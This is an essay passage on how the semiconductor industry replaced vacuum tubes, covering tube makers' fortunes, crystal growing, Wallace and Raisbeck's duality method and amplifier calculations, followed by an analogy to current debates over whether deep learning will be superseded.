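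Clayton Christensen blamed the tube makers' choice of customers. In *The Innovator's Solution* (2003), he and Michael Raynor argue that the tube makers spent heavily trying to make transistors good enough for the products they already supplied, such as table radios and televisions. Newcomers sold imperfect transistors for hearing aids and pocket radios, where customers would accept them. This account agrees with Time's report that RCA, General Electric and Sylvania were strongest in consumer goods, the largest market for tubes. But it describes a tendency, with at least two important exceptions. The hearing aid is an awkward example for the argument, because the firm that won over the hearing-aid makers was Raytheon, their main supplier of tubes. Philco also found a new use for its transistors, in early computers.

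Some of the newcomers' strength came from people who changed employers. Gordon Teal took his knowledge of crystals from Bell Labs to Texas Instruments, where he developed the silicon transistor. Fairchild's eight founders had left the company that Shockley started after Bell, and by 1968 Noyce and others had left Fairchild to start new firms. Harper North, who ran semiconductor research at Hughes, left in 1954 to form Pacific Semiconductors. These people came from Bell or from other semiconductor firms. Four engineers from Sylvania, a tube maker, founded Microwave Associates, but it made microwave parts and did not sell transistors for decades. The departures therefore help explain how new firms caught up more than why the tube makers slowed down.

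Fairchild's planar process then upset the industry again, this time hurting new firms as well as old ones. Transitron, founded in 1952 by the brothers Leo and David Bakalar, ranked second in both 1955 and 1960. The brothers became multimillionaires when it went public in 1959, the year Fairchild developed the planar transistor. Transitron fell to ninth by 1965, disappeared from the list by 1975 and closed in 1986. Hughes, the leader in 1955, was gone from the list by 1965. Philco, a tube maker, fell from third to eighth.

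The planar process helps to explain why so few of the early leaders, whether or not they had made tubes, were still leading in 1975. It did not work with germanium, so a firm that had become good at making germanium transistors had a second set of skills to replace within about ten years. Planar transistors did not reach the market until 1960, so they cannot explain why the old firms had only 37 percent of sales in 1959.

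### Tube makers in Europe and Japan

European tube makers moved into transistors, which suggests that a background in tubes was not fatal. Philips had more to lose than most. Before the mid-1950s, its British subsidiary Mullard had over half of the British market for tubes and similar components, according to Lake. But Philips had also had a solid-state physics group since the 1930s. The European instalment of EEJournal's *The Transistor at 75* reports that Philips was making 1,400 point-contact transistors a month by 1953. Siemens was also selling transistors that year.

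Some British firms were less sure about the transistor. Harry Metcalfe of British Thomson-Houston, whose job was to find out whether transistors could replace tubes, concluded that they had no future because they were too fragile and performed too poorly at high frequencies. The firm seems to have disbanded its transistor team in 1950, but it was making junction transistors by about 1954.

European manufacturers remained competitive in germanium transistors until at least 1964. They sold mainly to makers of consumer and industrial goods, who had little need for silicon. Success in these old markets left Philips and Siemens badly placed for the next one, which is better evidence for Christensen's argument than anything in the American record. Both companies hesitated to give up germanium and were late with integrated circuits. Europe had few military or computer customers to push them. Four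 American firms were selling discrete semiconductors in Britain in 1957, and 36 were by 1965. By 1978 European companies had 6 percent of world sales of integrated circuits.

Siemens and Philips fell behind in semiconductors in the 1960s, as RCA and General Electric did, but they were still making chips long after General Electric sold its chip business. Siemens spun off its semiconductor operations as Infineon in 1999, and Philips did the same with NXP in 2006.

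Toshiba, Hitachi and NEC, which had all made tubes, did even better. Demand for transistor radios raised Japan's output to 86 million transistors in 1959, making it the world's largest producer that year, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Trends in the Semiconductor Industry*. American factories sold 82 million. Japan's lead was in cheap germanium devices, and in 1961 its semiconductor output was worth $78 million, compared with $607 million for America's.

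The Japanese firms then ran into the same trouble as the Europeans. They were slow to change to silicon, and in the late 1960s their integrated circuits could not compete with those of Texas Instruments. But Japanese companies' share of world semiconductor sales rose from 28 percent in 1978 to 48 percent in 1989, when American companies had 43 percent. In 1970, an observer could reasonably have counted the Japanese firms among the tube makers that the transistor had left behind.

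Tilton thought that Japan's tube makers adapted more easily because they were small when the transistor arrived and had less to lose. The market was also growing so fast that a firm that stood still would have fallen behind. Langlois and Steinmueller add that the Japanese firms faced strong competition at home and took licences from new American companies such as Fairchild, while European firms licensed almost entirely from companies like themselves. The Japanese firms later set out to sell chips to outside customers, and could use money from their other businesses to build factories during downturns, when specialised American firms had to cut back.

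Japan's government also protected them with tariffs and quotas and kept American firms from setting up factories there, so their success doesn't reliably show what a tube maker could do in open competition. It does weaken the argument that management's divided attention held RCA back, because Hitachi and Toshiba were diversified too, and their other businesses gave them the money to expand. The Japanese record suggests that a tube maker's chances of leading in semiconductors depended heavily on its customers at home, its competition and its willingness to keep investing through a bad decade, even though the American record alone makes it look as though tube makers could not lead.

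## How much tube-era knowledge carried over

In general, the further an engineer's work was from the inside of the tube, the more of his knowledge carried over to transistors. In 1960, a radio receiver designer could still use most of what he had learned from working with tubes in 1950, while a tube designer had to learn about crystals or stay in a shrinking business.

### The device: from cathodes to crystals

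Tube designers needed specialised knowledge of the cathode. In most receiving tubes it was a nickel sleeve coated with barium and strontium oxides, which give off electrons at a dull red heat. Traces of gas can poison the coating, so manufacturers pumped out the bulb, baked the metal parts and vaporised a little barium inside the glass to absorb the remaining gas. They also had to hold the grid a fraction of a millimetre from the cathode, because that spacing largely determines how strongly the grid controls the current. Transistor designers had no use for any of this. They cared about how pure and regular the crystal was, and where the impurities lay in it.

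Crystal growing became the new core skill. *The Materiality of Microelectronics* (Lécuyer and Brock, 2006) follows the early industry through the people who grew the crystals, many of whom were chemists, metallurgists and mechanical engineers.

Gordon Teal, the chemist who later developed the silicon transistor at Texas Instruments, spent much of the 1930s at Bell Labs making parts for television camera tubes by depositing thin layers from hot gas. In 1942 he adapted the method to germanium. He passed a mixture of gases over hot filaments, where it broke down and left a layer of germanium, with the impurities he wanted, on a metal base.

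Soon after the transistor's invention, Teal drew on the history of the tube to urge Bell to grow germanium as a single crystal. An ordinary ingot consisted of many imperfect crystals. He reasoned that engineers had come to understand the tube by perfecting its vacuum, which removed the disturbing effects of stray gas, and that a nearly perfect crystal would similarly help them understand the transistor. Shockley saw little advantage in this, since a researcher could cut a fairly uniform piece out of an ordinary ingot. Teal's chance came in autumn 1948, when a colleague, John Little, happened to need a thin germanium rod for another project. They built a machine that dipped a seed crystal into molten germanium and drew it upwards at about a fifth of an inch a minute, while jets of hydrogen cooled it.

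Measurements soon settled the dispute. The charges that enter a transistor's base have to survive until they reach the collector, so a longer average lifetime makes a better transistor. Richard Haynes, in Shockley's group, had measured lifetimes of about 10 microseconds in pieces of ordinary ingot. Early in 1949 he measured about 140 microseconds in Teal's crystals, and by the middle of the year Shockley had changed his mind.

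Teal had taken a good research strategy from the comparison with tubes, but not a method for growing crystals. For that, he and Little used one that Jan Czochralski had developed for metals in 1918. Edward Herold of RCA had also reasoned from the tube. According to *RCA History*, after reading about Bell's transistor in the newspaper, he wrote in his notebook that he had wanted for years to add a third electrode to the crystal diode, as de Forest had done with the two-electrode tube. He had the right goal, but Bell's device was simpler than anything he had thought would work.

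Even skill with vacuums helped crystal growers less than one might expect. Tube makers had worried about contamination as much as crystal growers did, and had dealt with it by pumping the gas out. At his new company in California, Shockley tried to improve on Teal's method by growing silicon in a high vacuum, to keep out contaminants from the air. The machine short-circuited when his engineers switched it on in the summer of 1956, though the vacuum was probably not to blame, since one of the machine's designers traced the short to insulating rods that had weakened in the heat. But Teal's machines, which other firms copied, worked in a flow of gas. Dean Knapic, who left Shockley to start a crystal company, kept the gas in his own machine above atmospheric pressure so that any leak would blow outwards.

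### Skills in the factory

More tube-era knowledge carried over in manufacturing. Tube factories had high-vacuum pumps, hydrogen-filled furnaces, methods of sealing metal to glass, and workers who could assemble and test tiny parts by the thousand. Transistor factories needed all of these. Moisture ruined early transistors, as Zenith had found with its hearing aids, so manufacturers sealed the crystal in a metal can and brought the wires out through glass, much as in a tube. Fairchild's planar process also needed vacuum pumps to deposit the aluminium that connects the parts of a circuit.

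The best evidence for this kind of continuity comes from the San Francisco peninsula, where companies such as Eitel-McCullough, Litton and Varian made high-performance tubes for radio and radar, mostly for the military. Christophe Lécuyer argues in *Making Silicon Valley* (2006) that these companies' suppliers of materials and equipment became the foundation for semiconductor manufacturing in the 1950s and 1960s. Kenneth Flamm finds this persuasive in his review, *From tubes to chips* (Issues in Science and Technology). According to Hackaday, Charles Litton built tube-making machines, including glass lathes, and sold them to any company that wanted to enter the business. Students in Frederick Terman's tube laboratory at Stanford learned manufacturing methods as well as electronics.

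Flamm also points out that the book barely mentions Texas Instruments, Motorola, IBM or Bell Labs. The omission matters because Texas Instruments became the largest American semiconductor maker without any tube industry to draw on. Lécuyer and Brock describe how the firm began by operating seismographs for oil companies. Its engineers attended Bell's 1952 symposium and copied Teal's crystal-growing machine, and the company hired Teal that December. By the mid-1960s it was making half of the country's raw electronic-grade silicon. A local tube industry made it easier to start a semiconductor firm, but a company could acquire the most important skills without one.

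Tube factories didn't guarantee success either. RCA had large ones, along with laboratories that had worked on tubes for decades. Choi argues in *Between Research and Production* that a transistor maker's scientists and production engineers had to stay in constant touch because the technology changed so fast. RCA's laboratory and factory drifted apart in the mid-1950s, and he connects this with RCA's failure to win the market share it wanted. If he is right, RCA's weakness had less to do with its factory workers' skills than with how knowledge reached them. His explanation overlaps with the one that blames inattentive managers, and we can't separate the two from RCA's case alone.

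### Circuit theory and the duality method

Most circuit theory carried over unchanged. The voltages around any closed loop add up to zero, and the current entering any junction equals the current leaving it, whatever the components are. Engineers also kept the theories of filters and feedback.

In negative feedback, which Harold Black devised at Bell Labs in 1927, part of an amplifier's output returns to the input and opposes the signal there. If the amplifier has a gain of *A* without feedback, and a fraction *β* of the output returns, the gain with feedback is

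*A* / (1 + *Aβ*)

With *A* = 10,000 and *β* = 0.01, the gain is 99. If worn tubes cut *A* to 5,000, the gain falls only to 98. The same formula applies to transistor amplifiers, so feedback also protects them from differences between individual transistors, and those differences were very large in the 1950s.

Individual circuits were harder to reuse. Robert Wallace of Bell Labs wrote in his patent *Transistor amplifier circuits* (1953), filed in September 1950, that engineers at first generally treated the transistor as a sort of tube and put it into familiar tube circuits, often with doubtful success. Two weeks after filing, he and Gordon Raisbeck submitted *Duality as a Guide in Transistor Circuit Design* (1951), which gives a method for translating tube circuits into transistor circuits. The method starts from the fact that a tube mainly amplifies voltage, while the point-contact transistor,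 as engineers then normally connected it, mainly amplified current. When Wallace and Raisbeck plotted the transistor's currents where a tube's voltages would usually go, and its voltages where the tube's currents would go, the two sets of curves looked much alike. For one transistor and tube they compared, 1 milliampere in the transistor corresponded to 6.6 volts in the tube, which gives a conversion factor, *r*, of 6,600 ohms.

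If the new device exchanges the roles of current and voltage, the rest of the circuit has to exchange them too. Network theorists already knew how to find such a circuit, which they called the dual of the original. A capacitor is a simple example:

- The current *i* through a capacitor depends on how fast the voltage *e* across it changes: *i* = *C* × d*e*/d*t*, where *C* is the capacitance.
- To exchange the roles, replace *i* with *e′*/*r* and *e* with *r* × *i′*, where *e′* and *i′* are the voltage and current in the new circuit.
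- The result is *e′* = *r*²*C* × d*i′*/d*t*. This is the law for a coil with an inductance of *r*²*C*, so every capacitor in the tube circuit becomes a coil.

The same substitution gives the duals of other parts. The last column shows what happens when *r* is 6,600 ohms.

| In the tube circuit | In the transistor circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance *R* | Resistance *r*²/*R* | 100,000 ohms becomes 436 ohms |
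| Capacitance *C* | Inductance *r*²*C* | 0.01 microfarad becomes 0.44 henry |
| Inductance *L* | Capacitance *L*/*r*² | 1 henry becomes 0.023 microfarad |
| Supply of constant voltage *E* | Supply of constant current *E*/*r* | 250 volts becomes 38 milliamperes |
| Parts in series | Parts in parallel | – |
| Short circuit | Open circuit | – |

The designer puts the transistor's emitter where the tube's grid was, its base in place of the cathode and its collector in place of the anode. (In the more familiar comparison between the two devices, the base corresponds to the grid.)

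The method's greatest success was a push-pull amplifier, in which two devices take turns amplifying the two halves of each wave. The tubes in the circuit that Wallace and Raisbeck started from waste little power between signals, because they have a high voltage across them but carry almost no current. The idle transistors in the dual circuit also waste little power, because they carry a large current but have almost no voltage across them. Two transistors delivered 400 milliwatts in this circuit, while the same two transistors could deliver at most 25 milliwatts in the conventional one. The patent claims a larger improvement, 20 to 40 times the power, perhaps because Wallace had tried other transistors.

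Sometimes the translation simplified a tube design. William Doherty's 1936 amplifier for radio transmitters used one tube for weak signals and a second to help with strong ones. It also needed two networks that worked only over a narrow range of frequencies. A tube with one of these networks on each side behaves much like a transistor, so Wallace and Raisbeck could replace the tube and both networks with a single transistor. They then designed a version, using tubes and transistors together, that would work over a wide range of frequencies and had a theoretical maximum efficiency of 93 percent.

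### Where duality broke down

A tube's exact dual would invert the signal, but the transistor, as Wallace and Raisbeck connected it, did not. They could correct this with a transformer, but a transformer cannot pass a steady voltage, so the method was useless for some circuits. Transistors of the time also gave little current amplification, which made them correspond to tubes with little voltage amplification, so a circuit that needed a better tube translated into a poor transistor circuit. The theory itself had difficulty with any circuit that could not be drawn flat without crossing wires.

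The exact dual was not always the best circuit, either. Wallace and Raisbeck translated the multivibrator, which switches itself back and forth, in three ways, and thought the one version that was not a true dual might be the best. They also had trouble describing how some of the new circuits worked. An engineer could say that a capacitor was "charged", but had no equivalent word for a coil carrying a current.

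The junction transistor soon made much of the translation unnecessary. In a typical one, about 99 percent of the emitter's current reaches the collector, so in Wallace and Raisbeck's arrangement it would correspond to a tube with an amplification factor of 0.99, which could not amplify voltage. If the designer feeds the signal into the base instead, the remaining 1 percent controls the other 99, and the current gain is about 99. The base then plays the same role as a tube's grid, and the direct comparison works fairly well again.

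Wallace and Raisbeck had mentioned this possibility. Three months after their paper came out, *Some Circuit Properties and Applications of n-p-n Transistors* (1951) reported that Bell's junction transistors performed remarkably well in several respects. Duality had been a good guide to the point-contact transistor, but that device was about to go out of use. Handbooks were slow to reflect the change. Turner's *Transistors Theory And Practice* (1954) still had a whole chapter on duality, including a section on its practical limitations.

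By then designers had a better starting point, an equivalent circuit that *Design Theory of Junction Transistors* (1953) derived from the physics of the transistor. An equivalent circuit is a small network of ideal parts that behaves like the real device. Tube engineers had long used such networks, so the technique carried over, although the transistor's circuit was new.

### One amplifier stage with a tube and a transistor

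Comparing two simple amplifier stages shows which parts of a tube engineer's training still worked for transistors. One stage uses a 12AX7, a small triode from the 1940s, with an amplification factor of 100 and a plate (anode) resistance of 62,500 ohms, driving a load of 100,000 ohms. The other uses a junction transistor that carries 1 milliampere, has a current gain of 100 and drives a load of 5,000 ohms. The signal goes to the grid of the tube and the base of the transistor.

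One equation covers both:

voltage gain = *g* / (1/*R*₁ + 1/*R*₂ + …)

Here *g* is the change in output current per volt of change at the input, and *R*₁, *R*₂ and so on are all the resistances connected across the output. Wallace and Raisbeck give the tube's gain in this form.

- For the tube, *g* is the amplification factor divided by the plate resistance, or 1.6 milliamperes per volt. The plate resistance and the load both count as resistances across the output, so the gain is 0.0016 / (1/62,500 + 1/100,000), or about 61.
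- For the transistor at room temperature, *g* is the current divided by 26 millivolts, or 38.5 milliamperes per volt. Its own output resistance is high enough to ignore in a rough calculation, so the gain is 0.0385 / (1/5,000), or about 190.

A tube engineer could do either calculation, but he would find *g* differently for a transistor. In a tube, *g* depends on the size and spacing of the electrodes, so he looked it up on the published curves for that type. In a transistor, it depends almost entirely on the current, and is nearly the same for any ordinary transistor at 1 milliampere.

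The transistor's gain looks three times as high as the tube's, but this comparison ignores the current that flows into the next stage. Tube engineers were used to ignoring that current because a grid takes almost none. A tube stage has an input resistance of about 1 million ohms, set mostly by a resistor that the designer adds. A transistor stage's input resistance is the transistor's current gain divided by *g*, or about 2,600 ohms, so it has to be included in the equation whenever one stage drives another.

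| | 12AX7 stage | Transistor stage |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage gain with nothing connected | 61 | 190 |
| Input resistance | 1,000,000 ohms | 2,600 ohms |
| Gain when driving an identical stage | 59 | 66 |
| Gain from a source with a resistance of 100,000 ohms | 56 | 5 |
| Capacitor needed between stages to pass 20 hertz | 0.008 microfarad | 1 microfarad |

When each stage drives another like it, the transistor loses two-thirds of its gain and is only slightly ahead of the tube. With a high-resistance source, it does far worse, because the signal divides between the source and the transistor's input in proportion to their resistances, and only about 2.5 percent of it reaches the transistor.

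The capacitor in the last row passes the signal from one stage to the next while blocking the steady supply voltage, and a lower resistance requires a larger capacitor. Transistor sets therefore used many more electrolytic capacitors, which pack a large capacitance into a small space but can dry out. A commenter on Hackaday's article about the tube makers' 1960 booklet remembers that a tube receiver had a few of them and a transistor set had endless numbers.

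A tube engineer's way of setting the steady current could also mislead him. He could often apply a fixed voltage to a tube's grid and leave it there. But to keep the current the same, a transistor needs about 2 millivolts less at the base for every degree Celsius it warms. At a fixed voltage, warming by 10 degrees has the same effect as adding 20 millivolts, and the current more than doubles. The extra current warms the transistor further.

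Tube engineers, however, knew a remedy. They often put a resistor in series with the cathode, so that any rise in current reduced the voltage between grid and cathode, which limited the rise. A resistor in series with a transistor's emitter works the same way. If it normally has 1 volt across it, the 10-degree rise changes the current by only about 2 percent.

### Receivers and stored programs

Radio designers kept the superheterodyne receiver, which Edwin Armstrong invented in 1918. A radio has to pick out one weak station and amplify it many thousands of times, and it is hard to build a long chain of amplifiers that can all be retuned together. Armstrong's receiver mixes the incoming signal with a wave it generates, producing a signal at the difference between the two frequencies. The tuning knob changes the generated wave's frequency to keep that difference constant, so most of the amplifiers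 can work at one fixed frequency.

The Regency TR-1, for example, used the same method as home radios with tubes. To receive a station at 1,000 kilohertz, it generated a wave at 1,262 kilohertz and amplified the difference, 262 kilohertz. Tube radios usually used a difference of 455 kilohertz, but the TR-1's designers chose a lower one because it was easier for early transistors to amplify.

Computer designers kept the stored program. ENIAC's operators originally had to rewire it for each new problem. The mathematician John von Neumann joined the discussions about its successor in 1944, and the group arrived at the idea of storing instructions in the machine's memory. According to Langlois's *Computers and Semiconductors*, von Neumann's 1945 description became the logical basis of virtually every later computer. It specified what a memory and an arithmetic unit had to do, and engineers could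 build those from tubes, transistors or anything else that switched fast enough.

IBM's 7090 is the clearest case of carry-over. Its engineers designed it as a transistor version of the tube-based 709 and at first called it the 709-T. Both machines worked with numbers 36 binary digits long and used nearly the same instructions. An instruction to add a number from memory to a running total, for example, gave the same result whether tubes or transistors did the adding. The 7090 could therefore run programs written for the 709, so customers kept their software when they replaced nearly all the electronics.

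IBM had to choose this compatibility, because switching to transistors did not guarantee it. The company also designed the transistorized 7070 to succeed its tube-based 650 but gave it a different instruction set, so 650 owners had to rewrite their programs or run them through a slower simulation. By the mid-1960s, Langlois reports, IBM was struggling to support many incompatible lines of computers. Software had meanwhile grown from 8 percent of a computer system's value to about 40 percent, by one estimate, so losing it had become much more expensive.

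### Friedel's case for the integrated circuit

In an Invention & Technology article, the historian Robert Friedel places the discrete transistor in the older tradition of building circuits from separate parts. He considers the integrated circuit the deeper break.

Costs support his argument. In both tube and discrete transistor equipment, the amplifying devices were expensive, while resistors cost a few cents. Designers therefore used as few tubes or transistors as possible, as Regency did when it reduced its radio from eight transistors to four. On a chip, a part's cost depends mainly on its area. If a strip of silicon has a resistance of 200 ohms for each length equal to its width, a 20,000-ohm resistor must be 100 times as long as it is wide. A resistor 0.01 millimetres wide would then be 1 millimetre long and cover 0.02 square millimetres, including gaps of the same width between its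 folds. A transistor 0.1 millimetres on each side covers half that area. Large resistors were therefore no longer cheaper than transistors, though small ones still could be.

Capacitors were even less practical on a chip. The transistor stage described above needs one of 1 microfarad. If its insulation were a layer of silicon dioxide a ten-thousandth of a millimetre thick, the capacitor would cover about 29 square centimetres, more than a whole two-inch wafer. Chip designers therefore had to connect stages directly to each other, using extra transistors to make that work. They also relied on neighbouring transistors on a chip being nearly identical. For example, they could use one transistor to set the current in another, which tube designers could not do reliably because two tubes of the same type differed too much.

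The argument is weaker for manufacturing. Noyce's integrated circuit relied on the planar process, which Fairchild had developed for discrete transistors. Langlois considers the process arguably more important than the integrated circuit because it gave the industry its path of improvement. Manufacturers could put ever more transistors on a chip while the cost of processing a wafer rose only modestly. The break with earlier manufacturing began while transistors were still separate components. It also made some recent transistor knowledge obsolete. Lécuyer and Brock report that, until Hoerni showed otherwise, silicon specialists uniformly believed the oxide left over from manufacturing was dirty and had to be removed.

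The fate of the tube makers only partly supports Friedel. Langlois writes that the big electronics companies remained competitors through the era of discrete transistors and virtually disappeared as competitors with the integrated circuit. But the established firms had already lost the lead by 1959, before any integrated circuit was on the market, which means that much of their decline had a different cause.

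Chip designers also took several years to abandon the older tradition. Fairchild's first integrated circuits, in the early 1960s, arranged transistors and resistors as engineers already did with separate parts. Transistor-transistor logic was a clearer departure because it used transistors with several emitters, which had been of little use as separate components. Intel's single-chip processor of 1971 still ran a stored program, as tube computers had.

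Friedel's argument therefore holds best for circuit design and assembly. The larger break in how the devices themselves were made came earlier, when engineers replaced hot cathodes with crystals.

| Level | Kept | Adapted | Abandoned | Carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device | The goal of an amplifier with three electrodes | Depositing material from hot gas; control of contamination | Cathode chemistry and grid spacing | Low |
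| Manufacturing | Vacuum pumps, glass-to-metal seals, testing | Assembly of small parts | Making grids and glass bulbs | Partial |
| Circuits with discrete transistors | Network theory and feedback | Amplifier stages and ways of setting the current | The habit of ignoring input current | High for theory, moderate for particular circuits |
| Integrated circuits | Network theory and feedback | Digital logic and methods of connecting stages | The rule of using as few amplifying devices as possible | High for theory, low for design habits |
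| Systems | The superheterodyne receiver and the stored program | Operating frequencies and speeds | Very little, where the maker kept the old instructions | Very high |

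## Which part of AI would correspond to the tube

The tube was a single component, and engineers agreed on what would count as replacing it. Someone who predicts a replacement for today's AI could mean new chips, a successor to the transformer, a different learning method or some combination of these. The comparison with the tube is different for each.

### Comparisons already in print

Most people who compare AI with tubes or transistors are not predicting a successor. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, likens AI to the transistor because of its economic effects. *Three Observations* (Altman, 2025) describes the transistor as a discovery that scaled well and spread into nearly every corner of the economy, until people stopped thinking about the companies that made it. That July, he predicted that the phrase "AI company" would go out of use as well, according to Fortune (2025). Transistors did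 spread this way, though AT&T helped by licensing them to almost anyone.

*Vacuum Tubes and Transistors* (Loukides, 2024) also puts AI in the transistor's place, but because both are fragile. Loukides, an amateur radio operator, explains that a high-power tube can survive mistakes, while a transistor can burn out if it exceeds its limits for a millionth of a second. A transistor amplifier therefore needs sensors and computers to shut it down in time. He was writing about monitoring, as companies began to build language models into their products, and he thought that AI applications were similarly too complex and fragile, compared with older software, for people to supervise by hand.

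Two other writers put today's AI in the tube's place. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Carlini (2025) pointed out that physics rules out a computer with a million tubes per square inch, and that the transistor removed this barrier. He knew of no comparable law that limits language models. Carlini, who was about to join the AI company Anthropic, still expected something to get in the way, because scaling anything up by many orders of magnitude tends to cause unforeseen trouble. He admitted he had no evidence for this.

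In *The bigger story*, Sloan (2026) was looking at a plug-in tube module from the IBM 604, a late-1940s calculator, when he wrote that "we are using somebody else's vacuum tubes". He means that AI has decades of improvement ahead. Tubes went through generations of refinement, so his remark is as consistent with long progress within deep learning as with its replacement.

### Four possible mappings

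If the transformer is the tube, a successor would be a new component in a familiar kind of system. The transformer itself replaced the LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads text one piece at a time and was the usual network for language until about 2017. Researchers kept training networks by gradient descent after the change. Sam Altman has bet that someone will find another architecture with as big an advantage over the transformer as the transformer had over the LSTM. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a persistent critic of language models, quotes the remark in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* and reads it as a retreat. But Altman could expect a better architecture and still think that present ones will keep improving.

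Replacing deep learning would be a much larger change. It would resemble the move from hot cathodes to crystals, which brought a new physical principle and a new set of core skills. Most of the argument is about this mapping.

Chips are the most literal counterpart to the tube, since they are also electronic devices with heat problems. A new kind of chip could make AI much cheaper while running the same networks, as IBM's 7090 ran programs written for its tube-based predecessor. Such a chip would have little effect on the argument over AI methods.

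The last mapping reverses the roles, with deep learning as the transistor and hand-written rules as the tube. In the 1980s companies used expert systems, programs that stored a specialist's knowledge as rules. One saved a computer manufacturer tens of millions of dollars a year, according to Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026). But people had to enter every rule, the programs learned nothing, and they failed in situations nobody had foreseen. Like tube burn-outs, these problems grew in more ambitious systems, because a wider task needed more rules.

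The timing fits badly, however. Tube sales were still rising when the transistor arrived, whereas expert systems had fallen out of favour long before deep learning took off around 2010. Hand-written rules are also still in use, since ordinary software consists of them and every AI product depends on ordinary software.

### The dispute over whether deep learning will last

The best-known sceptics disagree about how much of current AI would have to be replaced. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, treats AI methods as a family tree and asks where a successor would branch off. He places Yann LeCun's proposal inside deep learning but outside large language models, and he expects Marcus's to combine deep learning with something else. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects a learning algorithm that nobody has discovered yet, though he hopes people don't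 find it soon.

LeCun ran AI research at Meta for 12 years and left to found AMI, which has raised about $1 billion. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports his argument that children gain more knowledge of the world by observing it than the largest chatbots gain from all the text on the internet. By his estimate in earlier talks, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, at 2 megabytes a second, has taken in 115 trillion bytes through the eyes, roughly as much as the text used to train a large model. The byte count is weak evidence, since most of what a child sees repeats what was there a second before. The argument is stronger as a claim about what text leaves out. LeCun accepts that language models are becoming very good at writing code (The News, *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*), but he does not think this leads to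 human-level intelligence.

Marcus has argued since at least 2022 for combining neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. He now claims that the companies have been doing so since late 2023 without admitting it. His evidence is the harness, the ordinary program around a model that carries out the model's requests and controls what information it receives. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the harness of its coding assistant, Claude Code, which contained more than 500,000 lines. According to Infobae, researchers in Abu Dhabi and London estimated that 98.4 percent of it was infrastructure around a simple loop in which the model outputs a request and the program carries it out.

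Lines of code are a poor measure of how much each part contributes, because the model's abilities are in its weights. The Infobae columnist, who builds such systems for businesses, gives better evidence. Until 2025, builders wrote rules for each case and used the model for little more than drafting text or extracting facts, because it strayed from the task after about ten steps on its own. Now the model supplies the subject knowledge and the harness manages permissions, tools and memory, so the hand-written part has become less specialised.

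The harness is not much of a secret either. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said openly in a 2026 interview with Kantrowitz, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that progress was "no longer just about the model".

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues that the human cortex is more or less one uniform learning algorithm, whose design is simple enough to fit in the genome and which was enough for people to invent farming, science and computers. Nobody knows how it works, so he concludes that at least one very powerful learning algorithm remains undiscovered. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare in technologies with so much money at stake. As an example of what is missing, he says no existing AI could found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help, and he expects language models never will.

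The brain shows that another method can work, but not that present methods must fail, which Byrnes says he believes but does not argue for there. He does argue more specifically about learning after training. He predicts that a model trained only on text from before linear algebra existed could not build on the ideas in a linear algebra textbook it was given, though nobody seems to have run the experiment. His reason is that the model's weights are fixed, whereas a human student's brain changes while she reads. For every word it writes, the model has to process the book afresh in a limited number of layers, and each concept depends on several others. Critics reply that a model can write explanations for its own later use, and that developers could keep updating the weights.

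Researchers call this ability continual learning, and the industry disagrees about how hard it is. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called its absence a "huge huge problem" that would take more than a few years to solve, and OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever agreed, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his company had evidence that the problem was easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. *Prosaic Continual Learning* makes the more modest forecast that better notes and summaries will make models' memory quite useful over 2026 and 2027. Patel says in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that models still lack abilities they need for broad economic use, but he expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people can, within a decade or two.

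The word "prosaic" goes back to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who wrote about "prosaic AI" in 2016. He thought people might build AGI without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence, perhaps by connecting a large neural network to simple mechanisms such as memory. He presented this as a possibility that safety researchers should prepare for, and the leading companies now plan to do it. Brockman told Kantrowitz that the long debate about how far text models could go was over: "it is going to go to AGI". In a February 2026 interview, Amodei returned to his old hypothesis that clever new methods matter less than computing power, data and the length of training.

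Brockman conceded that OpenAI could miss something. The company had shut down its video generation product, whose models it built very differently, because it lacked the computing power to pursue both branches. Everyone quoted here on the companies' side has a product to sell, though LeCun also has investors backing the opposite view.

The best recent evidence for the companies' position is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments whose rules a system must work out for itself, it scored 99.9 percent with a harness adapted to it and 62.7 percent with the standard one. With the adapted harness, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of the levels, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026). These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that such systems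 only repeat patterns from their training data. They are also much better than one would expect if deep learning had hit a wall in 2022, as Marcus claimed in a magazine article that year.

Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, accepts that the system is impressive and calls it "extraordinarily vindicating". Astra solved the puzzles partly by writing itself a compact symbolic description of each one, something he had long argued AI needed. He has a point about the symbols, but as far as outsiders can tell, a trained network wrote them, as someone who expected deep learning to learn the skill would also predict. Marcus notes that nobody outside OpenAI knows much about how the system works.

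The puzzles have closed goals and fixed rules, so success on them has little bearing on LeCun's doubts about the physical world or on Byrnes's company. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, also warned that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. Marcus estimates that Astra meets one or two of the ten criteria he drew up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage.

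The sceptics have still gained some prominent allies. In *Game over for pure LLMs*, Marcus counts Richard Sutton among them, though Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" had encouraged the companies to scale up. Sutton would rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions, and Marcus more on symbols and built-in constraints. Computer engineers in 1956 were just as divided about what should replace the tube, but nearly all of them agreed that it had to be replaced, and AI researchers have not reached that level of agreement about pure LLMs.

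### Function, defect and interface

The tube's replacement was easier to recognise and carry out because the tube had a fixed function, its main defect came from physics, and the equipment around it could stay much the same.

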